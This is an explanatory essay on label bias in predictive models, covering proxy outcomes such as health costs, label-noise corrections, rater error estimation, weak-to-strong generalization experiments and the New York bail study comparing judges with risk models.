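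*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* cites a stroke model whose significant predictors included colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury. None of these is relevant to stroke, according to the checklist, but all of them identify people who use a lot of health care.

Differences in diagnosis rates can reverse a risk ranking. Suppose 200 of 10,000 frequent users of health care have a stroke, and doctors diagnose 90% of those strokes. Of 10,000 people who rarely see a doctor, 250 have a stroke, but doctors diagnose only 60%. The records then contain 180 strokes in the first group and 150 in the second. A model trained on these records will rate the frequent users as higher risk, although they have fewer strokes.

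This record also appears complete, because it counts undiagnosed patients as healthy. If doctors use the model to decide whom to test, they will test even more of the frequent users and find more of their strokes. Mullainathan and Obermeyer warn that models can magnify existing errors as well as reproduce them.

### Three ways for the outcome to go wrong

Guerdan and colleagues' framework separates the recorded outcome from the intended one, and also explains how the two can differ. One cause is measurement error. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, give the example of pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood. These devices miss dangerously low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. A model trained to predict the readings would learn this error.

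The decision can also change the outcome. Suppose a school tutors its weakest pupils, which lowers their chance of failing from 60% to 30%. The school's records contain only the 30% failure rate. A model trained on those records may rate similar pupils as fairly safe, and if the school then withdraws their tutoring, 60% of them will fail. Guerdan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ordinary training underestimates risk for the high-risk people who would benefit most from help. The school needs to predict what would happen without tutoring, which requires a causal estimate.

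The remaining cause is selection. For example, a court knows about re-arrest only for the defendants it released. Methods for selective labels address selection but do not reduce measurement error.

Guerdan and colleagues divide model building into two steps. In the measurement step, the developer decides how to approximate the intended outcome from the available records. In the prediction step, a model learns to predict that approximation. Held-out data can test only the prediction step, because nobody has recorded the intended outcome. Every model includes a measurement step, even if the developer takes a column from a database and never discusses the choice.

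Researchers often skip the issue too. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on how people use predictive models to make decisions. In 66 of them, the experimenters treated the recorded outcome as the intended one, gave the person and the model the same information, and assumed that decisions did not affect outcomes.

### When more labels make the gap wider

Collecting more labels may not help if the labels are biased. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky tested this with *active learning*, in which a model helps choose the cases that people label next. They compared five ways of choosing cases. One picked them at random, and another picked those for which the model's predictions were least certain. The other three were designed to reduce unfairness, for example by taking more cases from whichever group the model performed worse on.

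Their first experiment used American census data from 1994, with a label for whether each person earned more than $50,000. About a third of the men did, but only a tenth of the women. The researchers imagined a developer who uses income as a stand-in for something else, such as contribution to the economy. To represent that outcome, they gave positive labels to randomly chosen lower-earning women until women had the same share of positive labels as men. Each model started with five women and five men and gained one income label at a time, up to a limit of 200. The researchers repeated this on ten random splits of the data and judged the models against both the income labels and the altered ones.

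The two labels gave opposite results. The model trained with one of the fairness methods was more accurate for women than for men when judged by income, and the difference shrank as new labels came in. It was less accurate for women when judged by the intended outcome, and that difference grew. The gap between the share of truly positive women and the share of truly positive men that the model identified had closed after about 80 new labels when measured by income, but it kept widening when measured by the intended outcome.

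The experiment's design helps explain why. A tenth of women had high incomes, but a third were positive on the intended outcome, so a model that reproduced the income labels perfectly would identify only about three in ten of the positive women, while identifying all the positive men. Each additional label brings the model closer to that result. The methods meant to reduce unfairness could not prevent this because they used the income labels to decide which group needed help, and so picked the wrong one.

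The second experiment used 1,471 Twitter posts, each of which about ten crowd workers had marked as offensive or not. People often mistake African American English for offensive language. For each post, the researchers kept only the label from the worker whose accuracy differed most between posts in that dialect and other posts. They compared these labels with earlier majority votes by workers who had been told to consider the context. The model gained ten labels in each of 60 rounds. Over those rounds, the gap in its accuracy between dialects approached zero when measured against the biased labels but grew when measured against the majority votes. In both experiments, picking the cases the model was least sure about looked like the fairest method but was the least fair.

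These results show what can happen but not how often it happens. The researchers invented the intended outcome in the first experiment and chose worst-case labels for the second. They also focused on gaps between groups, so a model with a wider gap was not necessarily less accurate overall.

The advice to approve more cases and record what happens is soundest where the recorded outcome is close to the intended one. A lender mostly wants to be repaid, so it can learn most of what it wants to know from loans approved at random. But an employer that interviews more people mostly learns more about whom its interviewers like. Ratings of chatbot answers may likewise not reflect what people really prefer.

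### Choosing a replacement

Critics of this approach can reply that every new label is also somebody's choice. The count of chronic conditions, for example, usually includes a condition only after a doctor diagnoses it, so it may still understate illness among people with poor access to care. It also gives kidney failure the same weight as high blood pressure. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that there is no single precise way to measure health.

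A better label may also be slower or harder to obtain. A university that wants successful students can use their grades within a year, but it would have to wait decades to see their careers, and people would still disagree about what counts as success. In medicine, a more objective label can bring back the problem of missing outcomes. Obermeyer (2023), in *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, considers which variable a model of blocked heart arteries in emergency patients should predict, such as a protein in the blood or a pattern on a heart trace. A test result is less a matter of opinion than a doctor's diagnosis, but it exists only for patients whom a doctor decided to test.

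Even a perfect measure of need might not identify the patients whom a programme would help most, though the health systems assumed that the patients with the greatest need would also benefit most. Liu and colleagues report that such assumptions can fail in practice, and that accurate predictions sometimes do not improve people's lives. They cite a study that found Wisconsin's early warning system for school dropouts had weak or no effects on how students did.

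Supporters of changing the label answer that the choice of label can be tested even if it can't be proved right. Guerdan and colleagues recommend training a model on one label and checking it against several others that experts consider relevant. The child maltreatment study checked its models this way, against substantiated allegations and services offered to families. A label gains support if a model trained on it also does well on the other labels, particularly if those labels came from different people or instruments. Developers can also calculate how large the measurement error would have to be to overturn a conclusion.

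In another test, the *oracle test*, the developer imagines a model that predicts the label perfectly and asks what would still be wrong. For the health algorithm, a perfect forecast of costs would still rank a sick patient with poor access to care below a healthier patient who sees specialists. For bail, one remaining problem is that judges may care about more than the predicted outcome.

These tests need to compare groups as well as overall results. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have approved cost, because cost is a reliable and well-recorded measure of how much care people use. The 2019 study partly supports this. Its researchers considered the three new models similar in overall performance, but the models differed greatly in which patients they selected. However, the overall results also showed signs of a problem,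 because the patients chosen by the model trained on chronic conditions had 41% more of those conditions than the patients chosen by the model trained on cost.

Comparing labels does not always require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) introduces AEquity, a method based on how easily a model can learn each label for each group. The researchers applied it to the same three labels of total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions, using 1,024 patients with equal numbers of each race, about 3% of the available data. They report that this sample was enough to identify the least biased label. AEquity is therefore useful for screening labels before building a full model, but the researchers used past records, so they did not measure how using a new label affects patients.

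Sometimes a developer has no better label and can change only the features. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) examines how the choice of features affects which patients the health programme reaches. Adding features can do harm when the label is biased. Suppose people who live far from a hospital are slightly sicker than average but cost less because they go less often. Adding distance to a model of cost will improve its predictions of cost while ranking some of the sickest patients lower.

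A developer can also predict several outcomes and show them separately, so that whoever runs the programme has to decide openly how much weight to give each. In the 2019 study, the patients selected for chronic conditions accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for those selected for cost. An insurer that funds the programme to save money therefore has reason to prefer the cost label, even though the other label would better serve a patient with untreated diabetes. The manufacturer's index gave some weight to both, but data could not have determined what the weights should be.

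## Which labelling errors average out and which the model learns

A model trained to copy past decisions can outperform the people who made them only if training removes some of their errors. Lapses that the recorded features don't predict tend to average out, but the model learns errors that those features do predict, such as the St George's panel's prejudice against non-European names. What the model learns therefore depends on both the number of errors and how they relate to the recorded features.

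Call a case *good* if the decision-maker should have approved it, judged by the intended outcome, and *bad* otherwise. Let a be the share of good cases that decision-makers reject, and b the share of bad cases that they approve. Label noise then comes in three kinds:

- *Uniform noise*: a and b are equal, and the same for every case. A clerk who enters one decision in twenty in the wrong column produces noise of this kind.
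- *Class-dependent noise*: a and b may differ, but depend on nothing else about the case. A cautious lender might reject 30% of good applicants and approve only 10% of bad ones, whatever their forms look like.
- *Case-dependent noise*: a and b vary with the recorded features. Reviewers may reject more good applicants with foreign names, or make more mistakes on long software patches than on short ones.

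Most real decisions probably involve the third kind, but the mathematics is easiest to follow from the other two.

### How errors change the approval rate

Let p be the chance that a case with certain recorded features is good. Decision-makers approve it if it is good and they recognise this, which has probability (1 − a)·p, or if it is bad and they miss this, which has probability b·(1 − p). Together these give

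recorded approval rate = (1 − a)·p + b·(1 − p) = (1 − a − b)·p + b

For the cautious lender, with a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the rate is 0.6·p + 0.1.

| True chance that the case is good | Recorded approval rate | Model that copies the majority decision | Model with a cut-off of 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 34% | reject | reject |
| 60% | 46% | reject | accept |
| 70% | 52% | accept | accept |

A model that copies the majority decision rejects the case with a 60% chance of being good, which it should accept. It makes the same mistake on every case with a chance between 50% and 67%. The model still ranks cases correctly, because the recorded rate rises with p whenever a + b is less than 1, so only the cut-off is wrong. A true chance of 50% corresponds to a recorded rate of (1 − a + b)/2, or 40%, so moving the cut-off to 40% corrects the error. If the lender needs 80% of its borrowers to repay,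 the right cut-off is a recorded rate of 58%.

Uniform noise leaves the usual 50% cut-off unchanged. If 20% of good cases are recorded as rejected and 20% of bad cases as approved, a case with a 50% chance of being good also has a 50% chance of being recorded as approved. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) describes this in terms of the number of classification errors, which uniform noise only rescales and shifts, so the same model still has the fewest errors.

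Noise that averages out still makes differences harder to detect. In the table, a true difference of 10 percentage points shrinks to 6, and detecting it takes about three times as many cases. If a + b equals 1, good and bad cases have the same approval rate, so more data won't help the model distinguish them.

### Correcting for known error rates

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed how to train a model under class-dependent noise when a and b are known. Training normally works by giving the model a penalty, called a *loss*, for each prediction that differs from its label. Write L(good) for the penalty a prediction would get if the case were good, and L(bad) for the penalty if it were bad. The corrected loss replaces these with

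- for an approved case: [(1 − b)·L(good) − a·L(bad)] / (1 − a − b)
- for a rejected case: [(1 − a)·L(bad) − b·L(good)] / (1 − a − b)

For the cautious lender, the penalty is 1.5·L(good) − 0.5·L(bad) for an approved case and about 1.17·L(bad) − 0.17·L(good) for a rejected one. The lender approves 70% of good cases and rejects 30%, and averaging the two penalties in those proportions gives L(good). The same calculation for bad cases gives L(bad). With enough data, the model's average penalty therefore matches the one correct labels would have produced, even though nobody knows which labels are wrong.

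Their other method weights mistakes on approved cases by 0.6 and mistakes on rejected cases by 0.4, which has the same effect as moving the cut-off to 40%. A developer can also train the model as usual and convert its predictions afterwards, using p = (recorded rate − b)/(1 − a − b). *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) develops a correction of this type. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) extends the corrected loss to deep networks and to more than two classes, replacing a and b with a matrix of error rates.

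Natarajan and colleagues tested their methods by flipping labels in six standard data sets. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the corrected loss was the most accurate of five methods on four of the sets and the least accurate on one, where the weighting method did best. One of the four wins, on the breast cancer data, means little because the corrected loss scored 70%, about the same as always guessing the more common class. The researchers also knew the noise was class-dependent, because they had added it themselves.

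#### Where the error rates come from

In these tests the researchers chose a and b by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping those that best predicted held-out labels. The held-out labels were noisy too, and the rule that best matches noisy decisions copies the majority decision, so this procedure can favour too small a correction. Natarajan and colleagues report that accuracy usually changed little when the assumed rates were somewhat wrong.

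The formula also provides a way to estimate a and b from clear-cut cases. Cases that are certain to be good have a recorded approval rate of 1 − a, and cases that are certain to be bad have a rate of b. A lender that approved 70% of its safest applicants could infer that a is about 0.3. This works only if such cases exist and the decision-makers treated them no differently from less obvious ones. The second condition is doubtful because people tend to make fewer mistakes on easy cases.

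For the 1,000 loan applicants with identical forms, a is 36% and b is 17%, and the formula converts the recorded approval rate of 50% into the true repayment rate of 70%. But the lender can't check this directly, because calculating a and b requires knowing whether the rejected applicants would have repaid.

### Estimating error rates from disagreements

When several people judge the same cases, their disagreements contain information about how often each of them is wrong. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method for medical records in which nobody knows the patient's true condition. It gives each rater a separate a and b and treats the correct answer as a missing value. For approval decisions, it works as follows:

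1. Guess each case's chance of being good, for example from the share of reviewers who approved it.
2. Estimate each reviewer's a and b by comparing their decisions with these guesses.
3. Recalculate each case's chance of being good, giving more weight to reviewers with lower estimated error rates.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers settle.

A simplified version, in which each reviewer is equally accurate on good and bad cases, shows why this is possible. Suppose three reviewers are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The first two agree on 74% of cases (72% when both are right and 2% when both are wrong), the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. An analyst who sees only these agreement rates can work out the first reviewer's accuracy by doubling each rate and subtracting 1, which gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, and then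 calculating (1 + √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24)) / 2 = 90%. If half of all cases are good, a case that this reviewer rejects and the other two approve has only a 51% chance of being good.

Two reviewers give only one agreement rate, which is not enough to work out two accuracies. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used two language models as raters and anchored the estimates with 400 human labels. With three reviewers, the agreement rates would also be the same if all three were wrong as often as they are now right, so the analyst has to assume that they do better than chance. According to *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021), nobody knew in 1979 when the method's answer was unique. Later researchers proved that it is unique under certain conditions.

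The estimates can be good in practice. In *BayesPath* (2026), a model read each tissue slide several times and labelled the organ shown. An adapted version of Dawid and Skene's method, which also used a first estimate for each slide, found the model's main errors, such as labelling heart tissue as muscle, without using correct labels.

The method relies on the assumption that, given the correct answer, raters err independently, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls the model's key assumption. Suppose three reviewers share a misconception that gives them the wrong answer on one case in five, and each also slips at random 5% of the time. Any two of them still agree on 90.5% of cases, and the method estimates that each is 95% accurate, when their true accuracy is 77%. The corn judges described by Armstrong, who all put too much weight on the length of the ear, would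 have looked reliable for the same reason. Hard cases also cause several raters to err together, and *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) points out that the model ignores differences in difficulty between cases.

Many approval records, including those from the Allegheny County hotline, contain only one decision per case. An organisation with such records may have to pay for second and third opinions before it can use the method.

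### Errors that depend on the case

If a and b vary with the recorded features, each kind of case has its own version of the formula, with three unknown numbers and only one observed rate. Suppose decision-makers approve 46% of the cases with a certain form. All of the following explanations fit:

| True chance that the case is good | Good cases rejected | Bad cases approved | Recorded approval rate |
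|---|---|---|---|
| 46% | 0% | 0% | 46% |
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 46% |
| 90% | 50% | 10% | 46% |

More data will make the 46% more precise but won't provide evidence for one row over another. The corrected loss is still valid in principle, but *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) shows that it now needs the error rates for each case.

The ranking can also be wrong. If the decision-makers reject half of the good cases in one group, its members with a 70% chance of being good have an approval rate of 38%. Other applicants with only a 60% chance, who face the error rates in the second row, have an approval rate of 46%. No single cut-off can correct this order.

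An analyst who can set limits on the error rates can calculate a range for the true chance that a case is good. If decision-makers reject at most half of the good cases and approve at most a tenth of the bad ones, an approval rate of 46% means this chance is between 40% and 92%. To narrow the range, the analyst needs correct labels for some cases or an assumption about how the error rates of different cases are related.

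### One-sided errors against a group

One such assumption is that two groups are equally good but reviewers have undervalued one of them. Blum and Stangl (2019) use it in *Recovering from Biased Data* to ask when a fairness rule makes a model more accurate. They suppose that the best possible model would accept the same fraction of groups A and B and be wrong about the same share η of each, with its errors spread evenly. Group A's labels are correct. In group B, which makes up a share r of the population, reviewers have mislabelled a share m of the good cases as bad, regardless of their features.

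Suppose 700 of 1,000 applicants belong to group A and 300 to group B. The best model would accept half of each group and be right 80% of the time. Reviewers have mislabelled half of the good applicants in group B.

| Applicants the best model would accept | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 350 | 150 |
| Labelled good | 280 | 60 |
| Labelled bad | 70 | 90 |

Ordinary training produces a model that rejects everyone in group B, because this lowers the number of apparent errors among those 150 applicants from 90 to 60. Blum and Stangl add a constraint called *equal opportunity*, which requires the model to accept the same share of the applicants labelled good in each group. A model that rejects everyone in group B must now reject everyone in group A too. Rejecting everyone removes 30 apparent errors in group B but adds 210 in group A, so the best model has fewer apparent errors overall.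 The best model also satisfies the constraint, because the mislabelling removed good labels evenly. It still accepts 80% of the applicants labelled good in group B, the same as in group A.

For mislabelling alone, their condition for recovering the best model simplifies to

2·r·m·(1 − η) < 1 − 2η

In the example, the left side is 0.24 and the right side 0.6. The full theorem also allows cases from group B to be missing from the data. If a share g of its good cases and a share h of its bad cases remain, the conditions are

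(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r·[(1 − η)·g·(1 − 2m) − η·h] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r·[(1 − η)·h − η·g·(1 − 2m)] > 0

The first condition ensures that rejecting everybody does not look better than the best model, and the second does the same for accepting everybody. If group B is at most a third of the population and the best model is wrong in fewer than a quarter of cases, both conditions hold no matter how severe the bias is, as long as some good labels remain.

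If group B made up 800 of the 1,000 applicants and everything else stayed the same, rejecting everybody would remove 80 apparent errors in group B and add only 60 in group A, so the constrained model would reject all 1,000.

The assumptions about the groups matter more than this inequality. Suppose the best model would accept half of group A but only a fifth of group B, including 80% of the good applicants in A and 50% of those in B. Equal opportunity would rule that model out even if the labels were perfect. Blum and Stangl acknowledge that equal rates of merit may not be realistic in every setting. It is impossible to tell from the record whether the rates are equal, because group B would have fewer good labels either way. Reviewers may also penalise some members of a group more than others, such as those with the most obviously foreign names. The noise within the group then depends on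 the case, and the theorem does not apply.

*Equalized odds* is a stricter constraint because it also requires the model to accept the same share of applicants labelled bad in each group. It excludes the best model in the example, which accepts 20% of these applicants in group A and 40% in group B, where many of them are mislabelled good applicants. A developer could instead give the good labels in group B three times their normal weight, to match their frequency in group A. Blum and Stangl prove that this kind of reweighting corrects for mislabelling when that is the only problem, but it can fail when cases are also missing.

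### Neural networks and wrong labels

Large neural networks can fit almost any labels, so whether errors average out depends on how the network is trained as well as on the noise. By 2017, experiments on image classifiers had shown that networks could learn the right categories even when random labels far outnumbered correct ones, and other experiments had shown that they could memorise training sets whose labels were entirely random. The usual explanation is that networks tend to learn patterns shared by many examples first and memorise individual exceptions later, so it helps to stop training early.

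Random labels are a poor model of human error, though. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied errors that come from a supervisor's limited ability. They worked at OpenAI, and wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. As a stand-in for people, they used small language models:

1. They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples.
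2. They trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to see how well it could do.

They measured success by the share of the gap that the student closed:

gap recovered = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − supervisor's accuracy)

In an image classification test, the supervisor was right 56.6% of the time, the student 64.2%, and the larger model trained on correct labels 74.9%. The student therefore closed 7.6 points, or 42%, of the 18.3-point gap between the supervisor and the model trained on correct labels.

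On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the gap. With the smallest supervisor, it recovered about a quarter. Adding a *confidence loss*, which rewards the student for confident predictions even where they contradict its labels, raised that to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the smallest supervisors, but sometimes more than 40% from supervisors closer to their own size. Reward models, which predict which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer, usually recovered only about 10%.

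The larger models had already learned a great deal from text, so the labels mainly had to indicate which task to perform. A credit model trained only on past loan decisions lacks this advantage, because it has no other knowledge with which to correct errors in them.

#### Same accuracy, different errors

Burns and colleagues also varied the kind of error while keeping the supervisor's accuracy the same. When the supervisor was a simple model that used some of the student's own features, the student could reproduce its errors exactly and hardly improved on it. When the errors were random, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When the researchers added random errors to the simple model's labels, the student ended up about as accurate as the simple model's original labels. It had learned the systematic errors but not the random ones, as Goldberg's models did with the psychologists'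 ratings.

In a more extreme test, the researchers wrote the supervisor's answer into every question. The student then only had to repeat that answer, and it recovered 0.2% of the gap instead of about 20%. The confidence loss raised this to about 5%, compared with 80% on the original questions.

Students copied some errors in the ordinary experiments too. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on language tasks, but finding the peak required correct labels.

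Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors, but Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold when people supervise strong models. Their students had never learned to imitate small language models, whereas a model trained on a lot of human writing may be very good at predicting human judgements, including mistaken ones.

#### When the student copies its supervisor

Theoretical work since then has tied the student's gain to its disagreement with the supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives the basic result as

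student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (misfit − ε)

Misfit is the difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's labels, and ε is a remainder that is small only under certain conditions. A student that matches its labels perfectly has no misfit, so it has no guaranteed gain. But disagreement with the labels does not by itself prove that the student has improved, because ε may be large.

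Researchers disagree about why a student model would fail to match its labels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes earlier explanations that attribute this to the student's greater capacity, stronger penalties for complexity during training, or early stopping. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) likewise concludes that the student should not be trained excessively, and that its supervisor's quality limits what it can achieve.

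*Trust Functions* (2026) says that students trained on weak labels still do worse than models trained on correct ones, and warns that confidently wrong labels can badly disrupt learning when new cases differ from earlier ones. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) considers supervisors whose errors are linked to groups, and proposes retraining the student on the cases it is most confident about. This should help if the student is less confident about the biased labels, but if the supervisor's bias is consistent, the student may be confident about those too.

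*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that, in the simple case of a linear model, the student learns the part of the supervisor's error that its features can represent and filters out the rest. If a loan officer is harsher on Mondays and also harsher on one postcode, a model that has the postcode but not the day will learn only the harshness towards that postcode. In one of the paper's examples, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. Choosing the most accurate supervisors can therefore be a mistake, because the student may learn their small errors but filter out another supervisor's larger ones.

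The filter also removes anything useful that the features cannot represent, such as the loan officer's knowledge of who had a steady job. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the supervisors give identical labels and only the truth differs. In the first, the supervisor's squared error is 11.25 and a student trained on its labels gets 8.25. In the second, the student does worse than the supervisor, with an error of 4.25 compared with 3.25. Even with unlimited unlabelled data, one could not tell which situation applies.

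Correct labels can help determine how much weight to give each supervisor, and a small number may be enough. Li and Cai prove that the best way to weight k supervisors depends on at most k − 1 unknown quantities, however many features the student model has. A lender with three loan officers would need to estimate at most two numbers, but to do so it would need repayment records for a sample that includes people the officers rejected.

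## Whether decision-makers know things the record omits

When a decision differs from what the file would suggest, the decision-maker may have made a mistake or may know something the file omits. A loan officer, for example, may have learned which applicants have steady jobs. A model of people's decisions improves on them only if their mistakes reduce accuracy more than their extra knowledge increases it.

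Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, give reasons to expect both knowledge and noise in court decisions. Judges rely on much more information than algorithms have. But in one study they cite, Louisiana judges gave sentences about 6% longer after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. In another, New Jersey judges wrote down how likely each of 960 defendants was to reoffend, and their estimates had a correlation of only about 0.2 with what had happened 20 years later.

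### Bail decisions in New York

The best-known test of judges against a model is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, working paper 2017, journal article 2018), which studied bail decisions for 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The researchers set aside 203,338 cases for a final check and worked with the rest. Judges released 74% of the remaining defendants before trial, and 15% of those released failed to appear in court. State law required judges to consider only that risk, so "crime" in the paper's main New York results means a missed court date.

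The researchers trained a risk model on the released defendants, using their age, current charge and criminal record. It predicted a 63% chance of missing court for the 1% of defendants it rated riskiest. Judges released almost half of this group, and 56% of those released missed court. Judges had therefore not picked out a safe minority within the group, but they might have known the risk and accepted it because they disliked jailing people.

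To separate poor prediction from leniency, Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges who heard similar cases, because which judge heard a case depended mostly on who was working that day. They sorted judges into five groups by leniency within each combination of borough, courthouse, month and weekday. The most lenient group released 83% of defendants and the strictest about 61%. If stricter judges had ranked people by risk as the model did, they would have detained the riskiest of the people whom lenient judges released. All of the second most lenient group's extra detentions could have come from the 12% of defendants the model ranked riskiest, but only a third did.

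One stricter group of judges detained 6.6 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient group and had 9.9% fewer missed court dates. A method called contraction starts from the lenient judges' releases and detains more people in order of the model's predicted risk. It achieved the same reduction by detaining only 2.8 points more defendants.

Contraction would overstate the model's performance if the most lenient judges were unusually good at spotting hidden risks. The people they released would then be safer than similar-looking people released by stricter judges, and a model trained only on the lenient judges' releases would predict too few missed court dates among the stricter judges' releases. A model trained this way predicted about the right number.

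#### Replacing every decision

The researchers also simulated a system in which the risk model made every decision. At the judges' release rate, it would reduce missed court dates by 24.7%, or it could keep missed court dates at the same level and jail 42% fewer people. The simulation needed outcomes for people the judges had detained. The researchers gave them the rates of similar released defendants, which assumes that outcomes are missing at random.

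Kleinberg and colleagues then weakened the assumption. In their worst case, everyone beyond the most lenient judges' release rate would have missed court if released. They report that the model would still reduce missed court dates by 14.4%, or detention by 18.5%. However, the rates they print imply smaller gains. Missed court dates fall from 11.3 per 100 defendants under the judges to 10.5 under the model, or by 7.5%. Detention falls from 26.4% to 23.4%, or by 11%. The model still does better than the judges because most of its gain comes from detaining risky people whom judges released, and those people's outcomes are on record.

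A similar simulation with 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties counted new arrests as well as missed court dates. The model reduced these by 18.8% at the same release rate, or jailed 24.5% fewer people.

### A model of the judges against the judges

These results show that judges predict worse than a model trained on outcomes, but not whether their unrecorded information helps or hurts them. Kleinberg and colleagues tested this with a second model, which they call the *predicted judge*:

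1. Train a model to predict whether judges will detain a defendant, using only the recorded features and the judges' decisions. It never sees who missed court.
2. Start with the people whom the most lenient judges released.
3. Detain more of them, beginning with those most likely to be detained according to the model, until the detention rate matches that of a stricter group of judges.
4. Compare the missed court dates with those under the stricter judges.

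The judges did worse than this model, which suggests that their departures from their usual pattern did not contain useful knowledge on balance. The table shows how far missed court dates fell, compared with the most lenient group, when each method detained the same number of extra people.

| Group of judges | Extra detention | Judges | Model of the judges | Risk model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second most lenient | 6.6 points | 9.9% | 13.4% | 20.1% |
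| Third | 9.6 points | 13.7% | 18.8% | 26.9% |
| Fourth | 13.5 points | 20.6% | 25.4% | 34.9% |
| Strictest | 22.3 points | 30.7% | 39.9% | 49.8% |

To match the second group's 9.9% reduction, the model of the judges had to increase detention by 4.7 percentage points, 28.8% less than the judges did. The researchers say it achieved roughly half the gain of the risk model. That is true of detention avoided, but for missed court dates the share in the table is between a third and a half.

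Goldberg had also found that a model of psychologists' judgments did better than the psychologists themselves, but they saw nothing beyond the file. New York's judges saw the defendant in court, and a model of their decisions still did better than they did. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that the factors that moved the judges away from their usual pattern "create noise, not signal". However, the test measures only the net effect of noise and signal. A judge who departs from a sound rule in 40 cases, for a good reason in 10 and for no good reason in 30, can do worse than the rule and still know something that the file omits.

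The model's advantage might also come from learning from many judges, since pooling people's judgements can improve them, as it did for Goldberg's psychologists. To test this, the researchers trained separate models on single judges' cases, and show results for the seven judges with the most cases. Each of these models also did better than the stricter judges' actual decisions, so pooling can't be the whole explanation. But the comparison was with groups of judges, so it doesn't show how much any one judge lost by departing from their own pattern.

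Judges were most inconsistent about the riskiest defendants. They released nearly all low-risk people, but the model predicted a high chance of detention for some high-risk people and a low chance for others. The researchers suggest that judges may give too much weight to striking details, such as a defendant's appearance, and too little to past behaviour.

### Aims that the risk model ignores

A judge who releases a risky defendant may have judged the risk correctly but cared about something else. Kleinberg and colleagues call this problem *omitted payoff bias* and tested several versions of it.

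Judges might tolerate missed court dates but worry about violence. At the judges' release rate, the model trained on missed court dates would also reduce re-arrests by 11% and re-arrests for murder, rape or robbery by 13%. A model trained on those serious crimes would cut re-arrests for those crimes by 57% and still slightly reduce missed court dates. Judges might also want to avoid jailing more people from minority groups. When the researchers held the Black and Hispanic shares of the jail population at the judges' levels, the reduction in missed court dates hardly changed. It also changed little when the model had to match the judges' release rate in each borough and quarter, which allows for periods when the jails were full.

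The data did not include family circumstances or employment, so the researchers used a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia. Eight of the 16 judges, chosen at random, received bail guidelines based on predicted risk. Their decisions agreed with the guidelines more often than those of the other judges. The researchers argue that judges who already balanced risk correctly against their other aims would have had no reason to change.

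More recent work suggests another reason the Philadelphia judges might have followed the guidelines. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail decisions that judges made with and without an algorithm's recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. As McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?*, decisions changed even though the algorithm's predictions had not. Albright interprets this as judges relying on the recommendation to protect them from blame if a released defendant causes trouble. If the Philadelphia judges followed the guidelines for this reason, their behaviour is weak evidence of how well they had been predicting.

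Judges' behavior before elections is further evidence that they care about how a decision will look. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before an election, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behavior soon returned to normal, and misconduct by released defendants changed little. A model trained on decisions from an election season would partly learn the judges' fear of bad publicity.

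### Mistakes that no hidden knowledge could justify

Economists have since looked for errors that could not be explained by judges knowing things the file omits. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, developed a test for such errors. Applied to bail, it checks whether judges who predicted accurately could have made the decisions on record. The test allows for judges having any unrecorded information, and for their willingness to release someone depending on a few listed features, such as race and age.

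Suppose a judge applies the same cut-off to all young Black defendants, releasing those whose risk of missing court is below it. However much the judge knows, the average risk of the people released must be below the cut-off and that of the people detained above it. Now suppose that 45% of the released defendants with long criminal records miss court, while at most 30% of the detained defendants with short records would have done so. The 30% limit comes from more lenient judges, who released some people with similar files. The cut-off would have to be both above 45% and below 30%, which is impossible, so the judge must be predicting badly.

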